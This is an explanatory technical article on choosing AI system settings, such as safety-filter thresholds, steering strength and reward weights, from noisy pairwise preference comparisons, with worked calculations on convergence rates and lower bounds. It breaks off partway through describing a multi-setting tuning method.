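# Setting an AI System's Operating Point from Preference Comparisons, and How Noisy Feedback Limits Precision

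## What does it mean to set an operating point by preference?

An operating point is the value an operator chooses for one of a system's adjustable settings. AI systems have many such settings, including the score above which a filter blocks a request, the sampling temperature (which controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of words), and the weight that training gives to one goal against another. Setting an operating point by preference means repeatedly asking which of two settings, or which of their outputs, is better, and choosing the value based on the answers. Each answer is called a comparison, and the person or language model that gives it is called a rater. A language model acting as a rater is called an AI judge.

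Opticians have long used preferences to set lens power. A patient cannot name the right power or put a number on sharpness, but can say which of two lenses is clearer, and after enough answers the optician has a prescription. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, give lenses and hearing aids as familiar examples of tuning by asking "better or worse?". But raters make mistakes, and these limit how precisely anyone can choose the setting.

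### Three settings that someone must choose

A safety filter is a separate model that screens requests before they reach a language model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested one on 970 prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful and 250 safe. The filter, Jev, gives each prompt a probability of being harmful and blocks it if that probability reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. Without the filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the safe ones. With the threshold at 0.50 it answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts, but 10.8% of the safe ones met a refusal. At 0.765 the figures were 4.6% and 4.0%. (An "answer" here is any reply that was not a refusal. When a coauthor read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts, six turned out to be harmless.)

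When the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.765, the system answers about 16 more harmful prompts and refuses 17 fewer safe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Choosing a threshold by a summary statistic still involves this judgment, because each formula weights the two mistakes in its own way. One standard accuracy measure was highest at a threshold of 0.60 and another at 0.74.

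Steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. A steering vector is a direction among those numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as formality. Researchers often compute it by averaging the activations over texts that show the trait and subtracting the average over texts that do not. They then multiply the vector by a number, the steering strength, and add the result to the activations while the model writes. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) showed, mathematically for a simplified model and experimentally for eleven real ones, that as the strength increases, the probability of most words connected with the trait rises, peaks and then falls as a few words take up most of the probability. They describe a "sweet spot" between strengths too low to change the behaviour and strengths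 high enough to ruin the text.

Finding that spot takes judgement. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned the strength separately for each of 36 traits of writing style. They tried whole numbers from 1 to 5, then steps of 0.1 around the best. An AI judge scored the output for coherence, and among the strengths that scored 75 or more out of 100, they kept the one that expressed the trait most strongly. Earlier work had generally used a cut-off of 50. The cut-off was also a choice, and a different one could have led to different strengths.

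A weight between goals appears when developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They may use two reward models, each of which predicts how good an answer is on one of the goals, and train the language model to maximise

w × (helpfulness reward) + (1 − w) × (harmlessness reward),

as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) does. The weight shows in single replies. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which applies weights without any reward models, a model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 flatly refused a request for sexually explicit writing. With a weight of 0.5 it declined the explicit version and offered a romantic scene instead. Replies in *Beyond Compromise* (2026) grew more detailed as the helpfulness weight rose. Some systems even take the weight as an instruction in the prompt: *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026)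 uses lines such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Few people could say whether 80 is the right number. Many more could read two replies and say which they would rather have the system give.

### Why compare rather than score

Raters use score scales very differently, which is one problem with asking them to score each setting and choosing the highest. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, first by scoring them from 1 to 5 and then by comparing them in pairs. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, even though they all had reference paintings for the score levels. Part of the spread may come from the art, since three groups of five each judged a different set of paintings. But the same experts agreed more about the same paintings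 when they compared them than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores.

AI judges can favor particular scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, and all 15 marks that the study compared with other graders' marks were either 3.5 or 7.5. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave scores clustered near 10 out of 10. The choice of scale also affects scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had one judge score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, then converted all the results to a range of 0 to 100. On one benchmark, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with one from 0 to 10, and 89.9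 with one from 0.74 to 1.48.

Some of these distortions don't hurt a search for the best setting. A rater who is equally harsh on every setting still gives the best one the highest score. The search suffers when different raters score different settings, when scores cluster so near the top that good and better settings look alike, or when the distortion varies from item to item. It did vary in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where 14.2% of the individual scores moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed.

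*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), the best-known direct test on people, gave seven tasks to online workers, 100 to a task. Some workers typed in numbers, and others only picked the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into orderings so they could mark both groups the same way. The workers who compared made fewer errors on every task, though the margin varied widely. Their error rate was 17% against 46% for distances between cities, but 29% against 31% for the quality of advertising taglines, where no right answer exists and the researchers counted disagreements instead. They were also faster, with a median of 84 seconds against 305 on the distances.

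A comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 could yield more than six. In the analysis by Shah and colleagues, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate, so comparisons give the smaller error only if the noise in each is low enough. They advise running a small pilot on questions with known answers. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons and that they know of one paper with the opposite conclusion. They would collect both kinds of answer, since ratings are quick and plentiful and comparisons separate the top items. Tuning needs mostly comparisons, because the candidates become more alike as the search narrows.

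The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges do better with comparisons than with direct scores. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five judges' comparisons matched people's emotional ratings of news items better than direct scores did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave answers features that please a judge without making the answers better. This flipped about 35% of the judges' comparisons and only 9% of their absolute scores.

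### The utility curve and the response curve

Let u(x) be how much the rater values a setting x. This function is the utility curve, and the best setting, x*, is where it peaks. When a task has right answers, we can plot something like this curve directly. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) measured a small model's accuracy on two reasoning tests at six steering strengths from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy changed smoothly, rising and then starting to drop at the highest strengths. For politeness or caution, we cannot plot u, and the rater's answers are the only evidence about it.

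Those answers depend on the gap, the difference in utility between the two settings: Δ = u(a) − u(b). A response curve turns the gap into the probability that the rater prefers a to b. Two response curves are standard. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

With a gap of 1, the rater picks the better setting 73.1% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either setting.

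Thurstone's model, which dates from 1927, starts from a picture of how the mistakes arise. The rater perceives each setting's utility with an error drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, and reports whichever seems higher. The difference of two such errors has standard deviation σ√2, which gives

P(a preferred to b) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ = 1 and the gap is 1, this is Φ(0.707), or 76.0%.

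The choice between the two curves matters little in practice. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, treat both as members of one family of smooth curves that pass through one half at a gap of zero and differ in slope there. Setting σ to 1.13 gives Thurstone's curve the same slope as the logistic one, and a gap of 1 then yields 73.5% instead of 73.1%. More importantly, under both curves the answer gets closer to chance as the gap shrinks. AI judges show something similar. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of answers only 0.19 points apart on average on a 10-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. When forced to choose, the judge still named winners, but on many questions with nearly equal scores the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

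### Utility without a unit

Comparisons reveal utility gaps only relative to the rater's noise. In Thurstone's formula, doubling every utility and doubling σ leaves Δ/σ and every probability unchanged, so the two situations are indistinguishable however many answers the rater gives. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if one problem has twice the utility of another and a response curve stretched to match, any method that estimates the slope of the utility curve from comparisons must be substantially wrong on at least one of them. Adding a constant to u also changes nothing, since only differences enter the formula. A rater who answers almost at random may therefore care little about the setting, or may care a lot and judge carelessly.

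Stretching or lifting the utility curve does not move its peak sideways, so comparisons are well suited to choosing an operating point. They are less suited to deciding whether a better setting is worth the extra money or computing time. For that, an operator needs an outside anchor, such as the high-agreement scores Zhao and colleagues used to put their paintings back on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an anchor, the usual choice is the plain logistic curve, which defines one unit of utility as the gap at which the better setting is preferred 73% of the time.

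### A caution dial

Take an assistant with a single caution dial x that runs from 0 (it answers almost anything) to 1 (it refuses at the slightest doubt). Let the rater's utility be

u(x) = −(k/2)(x − x*)², with k = 8,

and let the answers follow the plain logistic curve. The number k is the curvature: it sets how fast utility falls away from the peak, measured in units of the rater's noise. A setting 0.5 from the peak has a utility of −4 × 0.25 = −1, so it loses to the best setting 73% of the time. This is a fairly noisy rater. One with k = 24 would reject the same setting 95% of the time.

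A parabola is a reasonable choice because almost any smooth curve looks like one close to its peak. The theory does not always need an exact parabola, however. Jamieson and colleagues allow any curve that bends the same way throughout, with curvature between two fixed positive limits, so the loss grows at least in proportion to the square of the distance from the best setting. Real curves can differ from a parabola farther from the peak. They may be steeper on one side, as when too much caution annoys users but too little does serious harm. The best setting may also lie at one end of the range, where the curve has no rounded top.

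A chosen setting's location error is its distance from x* on the dial. Its utility loss is how much worse it is than the best setting. For this dial, utility loss is 4 times the square of the location error.

| Location error | Utility loss | How often the best setting wins a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 51.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.2% |

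Halving the location error cuts the utility loss to a quarter. A setting can therefore be noticeably far from the best one and still work almost as well, which is also why raters can hardly tell the two apart. Whether location error or utility loss matters more depends on the purpose. If only this rater's satisfaction counts, an error of 0.1 is negligible. If the setting also affects people who weren't asked, as a filter's threshold does, the location error itself matters too. An operator can get clearer answers by comparing two settings on opposite sides of a candidate value instead of two neighbours. The half-width, h, is half the distance between the two settings, and the query budget, n, is the number of comparisons the operator can make.

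The mistakes in the answers also come in two kinds. Random error, as when the rater misreads a reply or guesses between two that are nearly equal, favours neither direction and averages out as comparisons accumulate. Systematic error pushes the answers the same way each time. Suppose the rater is biased toward long replies. Refusals are short, so in pair after pair the less cautious setting gets a little more credit than it deserves, and the answers trace a curve that peaks below x*. More comparisons locate that false peak more exactly, but its distance from x* is an error floor, a location error that remains however many comparisons the operator collects. The operator may be unable to detect the bias from the answers alone, because a rater without this bias who wanted a less cautious assistant could have given the same ones.

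## How many comparisons does a given precision take?

The number of comparisons depends mostly on which two settings the operator asks about. Suppose the best setting on the caution dial, x*, is 0.40, and the operator is considering 0.41. Comparing 0.41 directly with 0.40 would take about 25 million answers to reveal the error of 0.01. Comparing 0.66 with 0.16, which lie 0.25 above and below 0.41, would take about 2,500.

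### Near pairs

Let e be the candidate's distance from the peak, here 0.01. The best setting has a utility of 0 and the candidate has −(k/2)e², so the gap is

Δ = k e² / 2.

With k = 8, this is 0.0004. For gaps this small the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so the best setting wins with probability

P ≈ 1/2 + Δ/4 = 1/2 + k e² / 8,

or 50.01% of the time. The operator sees only the share of wins among n answers, and chance moves that share around. When the true probability is close to one half, the standard error of the share (the typical size of its chance deviation) is 1/(2√n). The preference starts to show when the standard error has shrunk to the size of the departure from one half:

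1/(2√n) = k e² / 8, which gives n = 16 / (k² e⁴).

For k = 8 and e = 0.01, n is 25 million. With that many answers, the better setting still comes out ahead in only about 84% of such trials. Raising that to 98% takes four times as many.

The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, and halving e cuts the gap to a quarter. Halving e therefore takes sixteen times as many answers, so the number needed grows with the fourth power of 1/e.

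### Symmetric pairs

Now center a pair on the candidate x = x* + e and compare x + h with x − h. The gap is

u(x + h) − u(x − h) = −(k/2)[(e + h)² − (e − h)²] = −2khe.

The terms in e² and h² cancel, leaving a term proportional to e. In the example, 0.66 has a utility of −0.2704 and 0.16 has a utility of −0.2304. Both are much worse than 0.41, but their utilities differ by 0.04, a hundred times the difference in utility between 0.41 and 0.40. The operator therefore needs one ten-thousandth as many answers.

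By the same straight-line approximation, the upper setting wins with probability 1/2 − khe/2, here 49%. Each unit of e moves that share by kh/2, so a chance deviation of 1/(2√n) in the share becomes an error in the estimate of e equal to

[1/(2√n)] / (kh/2) = 1 / (k h √n).

With k = 8 and h = 0.25 this is 1/(2√n), which reaches 0.01 at n = 2,500. Halving the error now takes only four times as many comparisons.

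| Location error | Near pairs | Symmetric pairs, h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 25,000,000 | 2,500 |

The operator can use symmetric pairs without knowing k, by sliding the pair along the dial until the two settings win equally often and then taking the midpoint. This works with any response curve that gives even odds at a gap of zero. The operator can also estimate k from the answers, because under the logistic curve the log-odds change by 2kh for each unit that the midpoint moves. With a sharper rater, where k is 24 instead of 8, both designs need a ninth as many comparisons.

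The formula assumes the rater is no noisier with wide pairs than with narrow ones. That may be optimistic, since a very cautious reply and a very permissive one can be hard to compare. If the noise doubled, k would halve and n would quadruple to 10,000, which is still far below 25 million.

Both settings in the pair must also lie on the dial. If the best setting were 0.1, h could be at most about 0.1, and a precision of 0.01 would take about 15,600 comparisons. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) proves a similar result for noisy scores. When the curve is a parabola, a method can query far from the point of interest, and its utility loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof requires that the peak lie some distance inside the range, or that the method can query slightly outside it. The upper bound on the loss grows with the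 inverse square of that distance, just as the squared error here grows with 1/h².

### The cost of asking far from the peak

If the comparisons come from live use, wide pairs give users worse replies. At h = 0.25, each reply a user sees comes from a setting with a utility loss of about 0.25. An operator might therefore want the tested settings themselves to converge to the best one.

*Bounds on Query Convergence* (Pearlmutter, 2005) shows that when the utility curve is a parabola and each query returns a noisy score, the mean squared distance between the queries and the peak cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of queries. Bringing the queries within e of the peak therefore takes on the order of 1/e⁴ queries, the same fourth power as for near pairs. Queries that crowd around the current best guess add little information about where the peak is, because readings taken close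 together have little statistical leverage for estimating a slope.

Pearlmutter also simulated a greedy method that always queries its current best estimate. Across 100 runs, it quickly settled on wrong answers, and Pearlmutter warns that a standard statistical analysis of the measurements would not reveal the problem. The better method deliberately scattered its queries around the estimate and reduced the scatter as the estimate improved.

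Shamir found the same difference between searching and choosing. When the utility curve is a parabola, the utility loss of the final choice after n queries can shrink like 1/n, but the average loss over all the settings queried shrinks only like 1/√n. An operator who can collect comparisons offline, from paid raters or AI judges, avoids the loss from queried settings and can use wide pairs freely.

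### When the utility curve is lopsided

The cancellation in the symmetric pair relies on the curve falling equally fast on both sides of the peak. To see what happens otherwise, write z = x − x* and add a cubic term:

u(x) = −(k/2) z² + (c/6) z³.

The number c is the third derivative, which describes how fast the curvature changes along the dial. Take c = 24. At 0.25 below the peak the utility is −0.3125, and at 0.25 above it is −0.1875, so the rater minds too little caution more than too much. The gap between x + h and x − h becomes

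−2khe + c h³/3 + c h e².

Near the peak the last term is negligible. The other two cancel not at e = 0 but at

e = c h² / (6k).

An unbiased rater will therefore be evenly split between two settings whose midpoint is not the best setting. With h = 0.25, the midpoint is too cautious by about 0.031, three times the precision the operator wanted. A million comparisons would reduce the random error to 0.0005 but leave the bias at 0.031. Unlike the error floor of a biased rater, this bias comes from the operator's choice of pair, so the operator can reduce it by choosing settings that are closer together.

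Narrowing the pair makes the random error larger, since that is 1/(kh√n). With 2,500 comparisons, k = 8 and c = 24, the two errors trade off like this:

| Half-width h | Bias | Random error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 0.136 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

To find the best half-width in general, take the sum

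c h²/(6k) + 1/(k h √n)

and set its derivative with respect to h to zero. This gives

h³ = 3 / (c√n),

so h is proportional to n^(−1/6). At this half-width the bias is half the random error, and both are proportional to h², so the location error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). Halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. (Minimizing the mean squared error instead of the sum gives h = 0.152 here and the same rates.)

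Because of the lopsidedness, reducing the sum to 0.01 takes a half-width of 0.082 and about 53,000 comparisons, 21 times as many as for the parabola.

An operator will rarely know c, but a bad guess has a limited effect because h depends on c only through its cube root. With 2,500 comparisons, guessing c eight times too high halves h and raises the sum from 0.028 to 0.039, while guessing it eight times too low doubles h and raises the sum to 0.046.

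Research on noisy scores gives the same expressions. In *A companion for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Blum stochastic approximation algorithm*, Mokkadem and Pelletier (2007) analyzed a method that steps toward the peak using symmetric pairs. If the pairs stay too wide and the steps shrink slowly enough, the location error divided by h² settles at a constant, which equals c/(6k) in one dimension. In *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization under Strongly Convexity and Lipschitz Hessian*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed only that the curvature never falls below some k and never changes faster than some c. They proved that the best achievable utility loss is proportional to c^(2/3)/k times n^(−2/3). Squaring the location error above and multiplying by k/2 gives the same dependence on c, k and n.

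Chen and colleagues obtained the matching rate for comparisons. They estimate the slope of the utility curve, up to the unknown scale of the rater's noise, by comparing a point with another at distance h in a random direction. When the curvature varies smoothly, the estimate has a bias of order h² and a variance of order 1/h², so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ comparisons. Near the peak, the slope is k times the distance from it, so the error in location is the error in slope divided by k, and it also shrinks as n^(−1/3). Noisy scores give the same rate, so receiving only one bit per answer does not change it.

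### When the curvature can jump

The n^(−1/3) rate assumes that the curvature changes gradually. Some curves have a continuous slope but a sudden change in curvature, and the change may come right at the peak. Suppose the rater's utility follows one parabola below x*, with curvature 9, and a flatter one above it, with curvature 4. The two settings in a symmetric pair are equally good when

9(h − e)² = 4(h + e)², or 3(h − e) = 2(h + e),

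which gives e = h/5. The bias is now proportional to h instead of h², so narrowing the pair removes it more slowly. At h = 0.25 it is 0.05.

The random error near this balance point is 1/(6h√n). The sum of bias and random error is smallest when the two are equal, so both h and the location error are proportional to n^(−1/4). With 2,500 comparisons, the best half-width is about 0.13, and the bias and random error are each about 0.026. Their total, 0.052, is nearly twice the total for the smoothly lopsided curve. Halving this total of 0.052 takes sixteen times as many comparisons, the same factor as for near pairs.

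In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, this case has a bias of order h and takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, reached nearly the same rate with a complete tuning method that uses only comparisons. At each step, the method compares the current setting with a randomly chosen nearby one and moves according to the answer. After n comparisons, its utility loss is at most of order √(log n / n), which corresponds to a location error of at most order n^(−1/4), ignoring the logarithm.

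### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz method

The idea of climbing to a peak with symmetric pairs is much older than language models. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, gave a procedure that starts from any point and converges to the unknown maximum of a function observed with noise. At step t it takes noisy scores y⁺ and y⁻ at x + h and x − h and moves to

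x_(t+1) = x_t + a_t (y⁺ − y⁻) / h_t,

where a_t sets the size of the step. To use it with comparisons, replace y⁺ − y⁻ with +1 if the upper setting wins and −1 if the lower one does. For a nearly even pair, the average of these answers is half the gap, so the steps still lead toward the peak on average. On the original caution dial with x* = 0.40, a pair centered on 0.50 with h = 0.25 has a gap of 0.4 in favor of the lower setting. The lower setting wins 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the steps go the wrong way.

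Kiefer and Wolfowitz required the half-widths h_t to shrink to zero and the step sizes a_t to add up to infinity, so that the method could cover any distance to the peak. They also required the sums of (a_t/h_t)² and of a_t h_t to be finite. Later work dropped several of these conditions. *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, by Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, showed that the mean squared error can go to zero even when the sum of (a_t/h_t)² is infinite. For parabolas, h_t does not need to shrink.

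They also derived the best half-widths for steps proportional to 1/t, which match those found above: constant for a parabola, proportional to n^(−1/6) when the third derivative is bounded, and proportional to n^(−1/4) when only the slope is bounded. In a simulation on the parabola −x² with a constant half-width of 1 and up to a million steps, the squared error fell as n^(−0.99), compared with the predicted n^(−1).

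These rates apply only in the long run, and the method can perform badly for a long time first. Broadie and colleagues ran it on −x⁴ over a range from −50 to 50. The function is so steep far from its peak that the method bounced between the ends of the range for 9,960 steps before it began to converge. On the very flat parabola −0.001x², started 30 units from the peak with a step size of 1/t, it barely moved. Their formula puts it more than 25 units away after a million steps, even without noise. They fixed both problems by adjusting the step sizes during the run. For the flat parabola, this meant multiplying them by 1,987, after which the error shrank at about the expected rate.

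An operator faces the same danger, because the right step size depends on k, which the operator does not know at the start. But each answer to a comparison is only +1 or −1, so a steep stretch of the utility curve cannot produce a huge step.

### Smoother curves and better rates

The three rates belong to one formula. If the curve has smoothness α, the location error can shrink as

n^(−(α−1)/(2α)).

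Smoothness α = 2 means the slope changes at a bounded rate, and α = 3 means the curvature does. The formula gives n^(−1/4) for α = 2 and n^(−1/3) for α = 3, and approaches n^(−1/2) as α grows. Chen (1988), in *Lower Rate of Convergence for Locating a Maximum of a Function*, proved that no method can achieve a faster rate in general when α is an odd whole number above 1.

One way to exploit extra smoothness is to use pairs of two different widths. The balanced midpoint for half-width h lies at about x* + c h²/(6k), and doubling the half-width makes the shift from x* four times as large. Taking four thirds of the narrow pair's midpoint and subtracting one third of the wide pair's therefore cancels the shift, even if c and k are unknown. On the lopsided dial, with half-widths of 0.125 and 0.25, this reduces the bias to about 0.0004.

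But combining the two widths increases the random error. Even with the best split of 2,500 comparisons between them, the random error is 0.030, so the combination does slightly worse than a single well-chosen width, whose errors sum to 0.028. With 25,000 comparisons, the combination does better, at about 0.010 against 0.013. Extra smoothness mainly helps operators who can collect many comparisons, and only if the peak has enough curvature. According to *Exploiting Higher Order Smoothness in Derivative-free Optimization and Continuous Bandits* (2020), when the curvature is too small, further smoothness does not improve the rate, and the utility loss shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

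All these rates also assume that the operator can choose new pairs based on earlier answers. Belitser, Ghosal and van Zanten (2012), in *Optimal two-stage procedures for estimating location and size of the maximum*, compared this with fixing all the test points in advance, again for noisy scores. A fixed design has to spread its points over the whole range, so its error shrinks more slowly. With one setting and α = 3, the rate is n^(−2/7) instead of n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes about eleven times as many observations instead of eight.

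They showed that changing the plan once is enough to recover the better rate. Their procedure uses part of the budget on an even grid to get a rough estimate, then uses the rest in a small region around that estimate and fits a polynomial there. For a caution dial, this would mean a first round of comparisons across the whole dial and a second round of symmetric pairs around the apparent peak, with a half-width suited to the remaining budget.

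The table gives the rates for symmetric pairs with the best half-width for each kind of curve.

| Assumption about the utility curve | Best half-width | Location error | Utility loss | Factor in comparisons that halves the location error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a parabola | constant | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) | 4 |
| Its curvature varies smoothly | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) | 8 |
| Only its slope varies smoothly | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) | 16 |

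## Can a cleverer method beat that limit?

The rates in the table above are for one design, symmetric pairs with the best half-width. Another method might improve on them by choosing better pairs or learning more from the same answers, depending on the utility curve and the rater. If the operator can assume only that the slope varies smoothly, and the rater's answers approach coin flips near a tie, no method can improve on n^(−1/4). A faster rate requires a more regular curve or a more reliable rater.

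### Telling two curves apart

Mathematicians prove such a limit by showing that even an easier task takes many comparisons. Suppose the operator knows that the caution dial has one of two utility curves, both parabolas with k = 8, one peaking at 0.39 and the other at 0.41, and only has to work out which one it is. Any method that locates the best setting with an error below 0.01 could do this, so locating the setting that precisely takes at least as many comparisons as telling the two curves apart.

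With the wide pair 0.65 and 0.15, the upper setting wins 51% of the time if the peak is at 0.41 and 49% if it is at 0.39. By the rule of thumb used earlier, telling these two cases apart takes about 2,500 answers. If the operator may test only settings between 0.39 and 0.41, the most informative pair is the two ends. The upper setting then wins 50.04% or 49.96% of the time, and telling the cases apart takes about 1.6 million answers.

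The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how strongly an answer favours the true curve over its rival on average, on a logarithmic scale. If the upper setting wins with probability 1/2 + δ under one curve and 1/2 − δ under the other, the divergence is about 8δ² per answer. These divergences add up, even when the operator uses earlier answers to choose the next pair. The total for n answers is therefore at most about 8nδ², where δ is the value for the most informative pair available. While this total is well below 1, no method of choosing pairs and interpreting answers can reliably identify the true curve.

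### How reliability fades near a tie

Jamieson and colleagues used this kind of argument to show how the limit depends on the rater. They assume that the rater picks the better setting with a probability of at least

1/2 + m|Δ|^(κ−1),

up to some ceiling, where Δ is the gap and m is a positive constant. The noise exponent κ describes how quickly the rater's advantage over chance disappears as the gap closes. Thurstone's model has κ = 2, and so does the logistic curve, since both are nearly straight lines around a gap of zero. Noise with a sharper peak than the normal distribution gives values between 1 and 2.

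| κ | Advantage over chance near a tie | Utility loss shrinks no faster than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | exponentially in n/d |
| 1.5 | proportional to the square root of the gap | d/n |
| 2 | proportional to the gap | √(d/n) |
| 3 | proportional to the square of the gap | (d/n)^(1/4) |

Here d is the number of settings the operator tunes together. The proof, which covers eight or more settings, places candidate peaks at the corners of a small d-dimensional cube. It keeps at least 2^(d/8) corners, chosen so that any two differ in at least d/8 settings. The cube is too small for n answers to identify the right corner, so every method has more than a one-in-seven chance of missing the peak by a distance comparable to the cube's size.

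The case κ = 1 shows how much near-ties matter. Here a rater might be right 73% of the time, however close the two settings are. The operator can find the peak with a golden-section search, which compares two points inside an interval and discards the part beyond the setting the rater rejects. Each comparison leaves 62% of the interval, so nine correct ones reduce the whole dial to a range of 0.013, whose midpoint is within 0.01 of the peak. If the operator asks each question 25 times and takes the majority answer, all nine results will be correct more than 90% of the time. This takes 225 answers, and a further decimal place takes about five more questions, or 125 more answers. With a rater whose advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the gap, a further decimal place multiplies the number of answers needed by 100 on a parabola and by up to 10,000 on other curves.

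Jamieson and colleagues also built a method from this kind of search. It picks one setting at random, searches along it, and repeats each comparison until one answer has a clear majority. Two points with almost equal utility could require a huge number of repeats, so the method tests extra points. Because the utility curve bends, three equally spaced points cannot all have nearly the same utility, and at least one comparison among them is easy enough to settle. The method does not require κ as an input. For κ above 1, its loss shrinks with n at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, but is larger than the lower bound by a factor of about d.

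### The size of the search region

The √(d/n) bound is consistent with the 1/n rate for parabolas in the last section, even though every curve in the proof is a parabola. Shamir found that the difference comes from where the operator may test. In the proof, the operator may test only settings inside the small cube, which shrinks as n grows, like the operator confined to settings between 0.39 and 0.41. If the region has a fixed size, the operator can test settings far from the peak, and the best achievable loss for parabolas is of order d²/n.

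For other curves the square root returns, even if the operator can test any setting at all. Shamir proved this with curves that differ only near their peaks. Scaled to the caution dial, with z measured from 0.40, two such curves are

u(z) = −4z² ± 4mz / (1 + (z/m)²).

The second term shifts the peak's position up or down by about 0.35m. It fades as z grows, so far from the peak both curves follow the same parabola. Setting m to 0.0287 puts the peaks at 0.39 and 0.41 again. Telling the curves apart with the wide pair of 0.65 and 0.15 now takes about 7 million answers, compared with 2,500 for the two parabolas. The most informative pair, 0.429 and 0.371, takes about 370,000, and halving the distance between the peaks multiplies that number by sixteen.

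The curvature of these curves stays between about 2 and 14, compared with 8 for the original dial. An operator who assumes only that the curvature stays within similar limits therefore cannot rule these curves out. Shamir showed that the best achievable loss for this class of curves is of order d/√n. With one setting, that corresponds to a location error of order n^(−1/4), as in the last row of the earlier table.

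This limit holds for the worst-case utility curve, which changes with n. A real utility curve may not have a bump with the width and position that cause the worst case. If its curvature varies gradually, the curve looks more like a parabola as the search range narrows, and the faster rates apply.

Shamir's lower bounds are for noisy scores, but they also apply to comparisons. Checking which of two scores is higher gives a comparison, and if the noise is normal with a constant spread, the result is the answer Thurstone's rater would give. A method that beat the bound with comparisons would therefore also beat it with scores, apart from a factor of two.

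### The loss during the search

Average regret is the average utility loss over all the tested settings, and it matters when an operator tunes a system on live users. It shrinks only like 1/√n, even when the utility curve is a parabola, because more informative tests lose more utility.

A rough calculation for one dial shows why. A symmetric pair of half-width h lowers users' utility by about r = kh²/2, where k is the curvature. After n such comparisons, the error in the midpoint is 1/(kh√n), which corresponds to a utility loss of 1/(4rn). Users bear both losses, because the pairs are centered on an imperfect estimate. The sum r + 1/(4rn) is smallest when r = 1/(2√n), where it equals 1/√n regardless of the curvature.

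With 2,500 comparisons and k = 8, the choice looks like this:

| Half-width h | Average loss during the search | Loss of the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The narrowest pairs do badly both during the search and in the final setting, because they reveal so little that the operator keeps testing around the wrong place. Of the other two widths, the wider gives a final setting with one twenty-fifth of the loss, but users lose more than ten times as much during the search.

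Shamir proved that with d settings, no method can get average regret below order d/√n, even if the utility curve is a parabola and the method can test anywhere. The proof uses the same trade-off.

### Relative gradient descent

A complete method for tuning several settings at once comes from Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*. They call it relative gradient descent. The operator starts with any combination of settings, w, and repeats four steps:

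1. Draw a random direction u, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1.
2. Ask the rater to compare w + hu with w − hu.
3. Move w a fixed distance η toward the winner.
4. If w has left the allowed range, move it to the nearest allowed point.

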